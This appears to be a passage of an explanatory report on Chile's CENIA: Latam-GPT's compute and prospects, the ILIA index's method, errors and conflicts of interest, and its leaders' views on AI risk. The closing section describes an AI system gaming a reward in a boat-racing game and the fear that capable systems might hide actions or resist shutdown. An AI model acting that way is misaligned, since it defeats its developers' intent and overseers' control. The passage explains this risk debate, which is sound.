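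At the launch, the Chilean company Digevo planned to use Latam-GPT for customer service at airlines and shops. Its founder, Roberto Musso, said clients wanted their customers to get answers in local language. By the end of October, Latam-GPT was still not a finished application for companies or the public, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). CENIA and Microsoft planned case studies in education, health and public services. The new version of the model that Barceló planned would come later.

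Work on indigenous languages is at an early stage. CENIA's translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui is separate from Latam-GPT. The project's plan at the launch was to start with these two languages and later work with other countries on theirs. Version 1.0 of Latam-GPT officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English. It may produce text in other languages, but its developers did not optimise it for them.

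### Can it keep up with larger models?

Alejandro Barros, a professor at the Universidad de Chile, told AFP that with such a small budget Latam-GPT had "no chance" of competing with the major models. Rivero adds that large companies can adapt their own models to Latin America cheaply, so any advantage may not last. He also doubts that governments will keep supporting the project. In 2009, South American countries announced a shared fibre-optic network to reduce their dependence on the United States but never built it.

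Except on CHOCLO, Araujo's results support the objection on general ability. Gemma 4 has less than half as many parameters as Latam-GPT, yet it scored 37 points higher on academic subjects and 13 points higher on Trueque.

Soto argues that foreign companies will not put the region's needs first, and that Latin American researchers have had few chances to work closely with large models. He compared their position to studying magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. He does not claim that Latam-GPT will beat the large models. Aspillaga, interviewed in Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, said that the region should build its own expertise now because the chance to adopt existing techniques might be gone in five years.

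This is a good reason to train engineers and researchers, but not to choose Latam-GPT for a product. In *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), Araujo argues that the data may prove more valuable than the model. Developers could use the texts to improve any model, or let a model look them up when it answers a question, but only if CENIA releases the data.

### Servers and supercomputers

CENIA's own computers are too small to train a model like Latam-GPT. According to its report for 2024, it had two servers with eight A100 GPUs each and spent about US$40,000 to link them. Even at their theoretical top speed, these 16 GPUs would have needed more than nine months for the continued pre-training. CENIA therefore rented computing from Amazon Web Services, in coordination with the Chilean foundation Data Observatory.

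CENIA hopes to move later versions of Latam-GPT to a new centre at the Universidad de Tarapacá in Arica, in the far north of Chile. Its 2024 report described about 25 servers with 200 H100 GPUs, at a cost of US$10 million. By early 2026 the plan was for 12 servers with 96 H200 GPUs. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same computing speed, so the new plan has roughly half the computing power. That would still be enough to repeat Latam-GPT's continued pre-training in five or six weeks.

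Rivero wrote in March 2026 as if the Tarapacá centre already existed, but the ministry's report from about the same time says preparations for it were still under way.

CENIA is also a partner in SCAI-Lab, a supercomputing laboratory for AI led by the Universidad de Chile. The consortium has 65 members, including universities, companies and foundations. The development agency Corfo chose SCAI-Lab in April 2025 as one of two national centres. Inria Chile (2025) writes that SCAI-Lab will receive "$7 billion", which means pesos, since the two centres share 14 billion pesos. CMM's *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI* (2025) gives the amount as US$7 million.

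More than half of this money is for computers, and the rest helps pay for engineers, electricity and other running costs. Corfo requires each centre to reserve at least 10% of its capacity for the public sector. SCAI-Lab expects to serve more than 700 projects in its first year, but its members have to set up a new corporation before they can buy equipment. In early 2026, neither centre had received its money or started work.

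It is unclear whether the Tarapacá centre or SCAI-Lab has begun operating since then. Chile starts from a weak position, since Brazil has about 90% of the region's GPU capacity, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). In October 2026, Latam-GPT was running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. That month, Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year cooperation agreement, with US$250,000 in Azure credits for the first phase. The credits last until February 2027.

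## ILIA and advice to government

CENIA advises the Chilean state through its leaders' work with ministries and the Senate. It also influences policy across the region through its yearly index, ILIA, which includes recommended next steps for governments.

### Who makes ILIA and who pays for it

The first edition, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index* (2023), covered 12 countries. The development bank CAF and the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, jointly gave US$45,000 for it. The index grew to 19 countries in 2024 and 20 in 2026.

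CENIA now produces ILIA with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Four people from CENIA and three from ECLAC coordinated the 2025 edition, and the European Union financed it, according to *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). CENIA's share of the work also depends on its ANID grant.

The report thanks staff at Google and Amazon Web Services for helping to keep the index going. It includes one case study on the benefits of each company's technology and two on CENIA's own projects, Latam-GPT and the GerencIA course. The case studies promote the work of organisations behind the report, though they do not affect any country's score.

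### How the score works

The 2025 edition has more than 100 sub-indicators, such as mobile download speed and the number of AI publications per million people. CENIA and ECLAC group them into three dimensions. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, give these weights:

| Dimension | Share of total score | Parts, with their share of the dimension |
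|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors | 40% | Infrastructure 45%, human talent 30%, data 25% |
| Research, development and adoption | 35% | Research 40%, innovation and development 30%, adoption 30% |
| Governance | 25% | Vision and institutions 50%, regulation 30%, international engagement 20% |

The team first converts each raw figure to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

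A score of 100 therefore means the best result among the Latin American and Caribbean countries, which may still be poor by world standards. A country can also lose points without getting worse if the leader improves. For measures where lower is better, such as the price of broadband, the team reverses the scale.

When a country has no data for a sub-indicator, the team estimates a value from related measures or borrows one from a similar country. For research spending, for example, it gave the Dominican Republic the same score as Guatemala because both countries have very few patent applications per million people.

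Chile's 2025 result shows how the parts combine. It scored 82.10 for connectivity, 37.21 for computing and 53.84 for devices. Connectivity makes up half of the infrastructure score and the other two a quarter each, which gives 63.81. Adding data (65.77) and human talent (66.75) gives the first dimension:

enabling factors = 0.45 × 63.81 + 0.25 × 65.77 + 0.30 × 66.75 = 65.18

The same procedure gives 67.65 for research, development and adoption, and 83.24 for governance. The total is then:

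ILIA score = 0.40 × 65.18 + 0.35 × 67.65 + 0.25 × 83.24 = 70.56

Multiplying the weights together gives each part's share of the total score. Computing accounts for only 4.5%, while vision and institutions, which covers a country's AI strategy, the bodies in charge of it and public involvement, accounts for 12.5%.

A government can therefore raise its ILIA score quickly by adopting a strategy. Costa Rica rose from 41.08 points in 2024 to 53.83 in 2025, after formally adopting its first national AI strategy. Governance accounted for 10.7 of the 12.75 extra points. Changes to the method may explain part of the rise, and Soto and colleagues warn against comparing the two years directly.

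### The 2026 results

CENIA and ECLAC presented the fourth edition of ILIA in Santiago on 20 October 2026. Chile came first for the fourth year in a row, as Corvalán (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*. The scores below come from Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026), and the group names from the 2025 edition.

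| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Pioneers (above 60) | Chile 71.4, Brazil 68.4, Uruguay 67.0 |
| Adopters (35 to 60) | Colombia 56.8, Costa Rica 56.0, Argentina 55.6, Peru 52.7, Mexico 52.0, Ecuador 51.8, Dominican Republic 45.1, Panama 39.3, El Salvador 37.9, Trinidad and Tobago 35.5 |
| Explorers (below 35) | Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras, Venezuela |

This edition also compared the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. Chile was well behind them in infrastructure, research and adoption. Brazil has most of the region's processing capacity, but Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil, according to TeleSemana.

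Businesses have been slow to adopt AI. TeleSemana reported that about 28% of large companies in the region use it, compared with 13% of medium-sized companies and 7% of small ones. Uruguay leads in all three groups. Schools are moving faster. Eleven of the 20 countries now include AI in the curriculum, up from 6 of 19 in the 2025 edition.

The 2026 edition also found that 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy. But only Brazil and Colombia have given theirs a budget, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). If the weights are still similar to those of 2025, this is a weakness of the index as well as of the countries, because a country can score well for a strategy it has not funded.

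At the launch, Raúl Katz, a former research director at a Columbia University institute, was less worried about computing than about universities' failure to update their courses. He said the region had enough capacity to run the AI systems expected around the end of the decade. But running finished models is different from training new ones, and Latam-GPT shows how much the region still depends on foreign computers for training.

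The 2026 edition recommends clearer rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections. It describes the lack of specific rules as an obstacle to training local models and gives Latam-GPT as an example, since the project could collect less text because it needed agreements with data owners. Clearer rules could help many researchers, but they would help CENIA directly, so it has an interest in the outcome.

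### A Chilean index with Chile in first place

CENIA helps choose the measures and weights of ILIA, an index that Chile has always led. CENIA's work also raises Chile's score, because the research indicator, which makes up 14% of the total, includes AI publications, conference papers and research centres. Any reasonable index would count these, but CENIA helps decide how much weight they get.

Some people also work on both the index and the policies it assesses. Álvaro Soto took part in updating Chile's national AI policy and then helped coordinate the 2025 index, in which the country's strategy scored 88.89 out of 100. Antonia Moreno is ILIA's executive secretary and CENIA's head of public advocacy, according to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026). After the 2026 launch, she said Chile was doing well in the index but still had a lot to do.

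There are several safeguards:

- ECLAC, which represents no single country, is a co-producer.
- Much of the data comes from outside organisations, including LinkedIn, GitHub and the mobile industry body GSMA.
- CENIA and ECLAC publish the weights, the formulas and most of the steps for filling gaps.
- A committee of 70 experts from 18 countries helps to find data and check results.

These safeguards have limits. Some of the figures from the course website Coursera and the region's supercomputing network are not public, so outsiders cannot check them. The expert committee had only ten days to comment on the 2025 draft, and ECLAC published the report without a formal editorial review.

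The results are better evidence that Chile's lead does not depend on favourable weights. In 2025 it came first in two of the three dimensions and second in governance. Changing the dimensions' weights could therefore put only the governance leader ahead of Chile, and only if governance counted for more. The report also includes poor results for Chile, which ranked 12th for AI in industry, 13th for software development and 17th for the share of women among its AI authors. Choosing different sub-indicators could still change the ranking.

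Errors have been a more definite problem than favouritism. While preparing the 2025 edition, the team found that spreadsheet errors had distorted the 2024 scores. It had left conference papers out of the research indicator, counted research a second time under innovation, and divided the number of "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least US$1 billion) in some countries by another country's population. The corrections lowered Chile's score from 73.07 to 70.19 and Brazil's from 69.30 to 64.27, so Chile's lead over Brazil grew from 3.8 points to 5.9.

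The team published these corrections and moved much of the work from spreadsheets to computer code, but the corrected figures for unicorns also look wrong. Uruguay has none, yet its corrected score is 52.84. Brazil's is 39.27, although the published formula gives about 80. Even if these figures went into the corrected totals, they would have lowered Brazil's total by at most about two points, too little to change which country ranked first. The 2025 country files also contain errors. In Costa Rica's summary table, for example, governance scores appear in the rows for research.

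### The national AI policy

Chile adopted its National Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2021. Soto took part in the 2024 update, which the government made official by decree in January 2025. The policy runs until 2031 and has 70 goals. It covers enabling factors, the development and use of AI, and governance and ethics. Most of the update's changes were to governance and ethics. Soto and colleagues list CENIA among the bodies that carry out the policy, along with the science ministry, universities and companies.

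It is unclear which changes, if any, came from Soto. The policy's three areas closely match ILIA's three dimensions. These are common ways to divide the subject, so the similarity may mean little, but ILIA could favour a country whose policy is organised the same way. The policy does not state a total budget and relies on state funds and international cooperation.

### Advice to the Senate and the AI bill

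Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's general manager, led the Senate's working group on talent. It is unclear what the group recommended or whether the government acted on it. In ILIA 2025, Durán and his colleagues argued that Latin America has many people with a basic understanding of AI but too few specialists, and called for more advanced academic and professional training.

Soto and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They point out that the region's average score for AI literacy is about four times its score for advanced talent. But each score is relative to the best and worst countries in the region on that measure, so a low average for advanced talent may only mean that one or two countries are far ahead. Chile scored 69.77 when the average was 13.32. The number of doctoral programmes is better evidence. In 2025, 11 of the 19 countries had none in AI.

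The government introduced an AI bill, Boletín 16821-19, in May 2024. It would ban some uses of AI, set strict rules for high-risk systems and require others to be transparent. Congress was still considering it when ILIA's country files came out in March 2026, and Chile had no law specifically about AI. Chile's file dates the start of Congress's review to 2021, apparently because of a mix-up with the national policy.

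Soto and Claudia López, who co-leads CENIA's research on human-centred AI, both gave evidence to the Senate on the bill. It is unclear what changes each asked for and whether the text changed as a result. More generally, Soto and Durán complained in their introduction to ILIA 2025 that the region often gives priority to "regulatory debates that may inadvertently hinder technological development".

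Chile has little reason to pass the bill for the sake of its ILIA ranking. AI regulation makes up only 0.75% of the total score, and Chile already scored 50 out of 100 on it in 2025. Full marks would have added less than 0.4 points to its total.

President José Antonio Kast's government took office in March 2026. At the ILIA launch in October, its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, said the government was studying how Chile could use its natural resources and mining experience to enter other parts of the technology industry, such as semiconductors. "We should have started earlier," she said, according to TeleSemana. Her comments suggest an interest in industrial policy, but they do not show whether the government supports the AI bill or how far the bill has progressed.

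### The register of public algorithms

Chilean public bodies use algorithms to help make decisions and deliver services. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, runs a public register of these systems that describes what they do and who uses them. The university is one of CENIA's founders. CENIA's researchers in human-centred AI have worked on a register of this kind, but it is unclear how much they contributed to GobLab's.

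A register helps citizens and journalists find out where the state uses algorithms, but it takes further testing to tell whether a system is accurate or fair.

### What CENIA's leaders think about AI risk

Durán told Ferraro that AI's impact poses a real risk "in the wrong hands". Durán attributes this risk to irresponsible use rather than to the technology itself.

In 24 Horas' *Rodrigo Durán (Cenia)* (2026), Durán responded to Bill Gates's warnings about job losses and cyberattacks. He also warned that China and the United States dominate AI development. He was less worried about AI taking over whole occupations, saying that no job in Chile consists entirely of tasks that generative AI could speed up.

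Soto talks more about using AI well than about preventing disasters. In December 2025 he told TVN that using AI beneficially was a challenge, and discussed computing, data, adoption and transparency as priorities for 2026. The setting was friendly, since CENIA is the editorial partner of the series that carried the interview. At the 2026 ILIA launch he described AI as part of a computing revolution that began 80 years ago, and asked how countries should prepare people for it.

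People who focus on misuse can still favour strong regulation. Loreto Bravo, a Chilean member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, also thinks that the main risks come from malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But she wants controls on the release of new models as well as more research on defences, according to El Mostrador's *Experta ONU, Loreto Bravo y riesgos de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). El Mostrador's opinion column *La IA nos quiere aniquilar* (2026) goes further and argues that the state should be able to stop AI projects that endanger people.

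Researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell argue that an advanced AI system could be dangerous even if everyone who built and used it meant well. Developers train a modern AI system to score well on some measure instead of writing its goals line by line, and it may learn to score well in a way they did not intend. In 2016, for example, OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race.

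That mistake was harmless and easy to see. These researchers fear that a much more capable system could pursue an unintended goal in the real world, and that it might hide its actions or resist being switched off to achieve that goal. Critics reply that this scenario is speculative and that harms from present-day systems deserve more attention.

Durán could answer that releasing a system without enough testing is irresponsible use. The two sides would then agree about who is to blame but might still disagree about what to do. Governments can concentrate on punishing misuse and regulating sensitive applications if the danger lies mainly in how people use AI. But if well-meaning developers can also lose control of a system, governments need to examine the most capable models before release, and perhaps limit their development.

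CENIA does not appear to have answered this argument directly. In ILIA 2025, Soto and Durán called for rigorous tests of AI systems' safety and "alignment with human objectives", which suggests they accept that a system can behave in ways its developers did not intend. They did not say whether they think such a system could cause a catastrophe, or what Chile should do about models that other countries develop.
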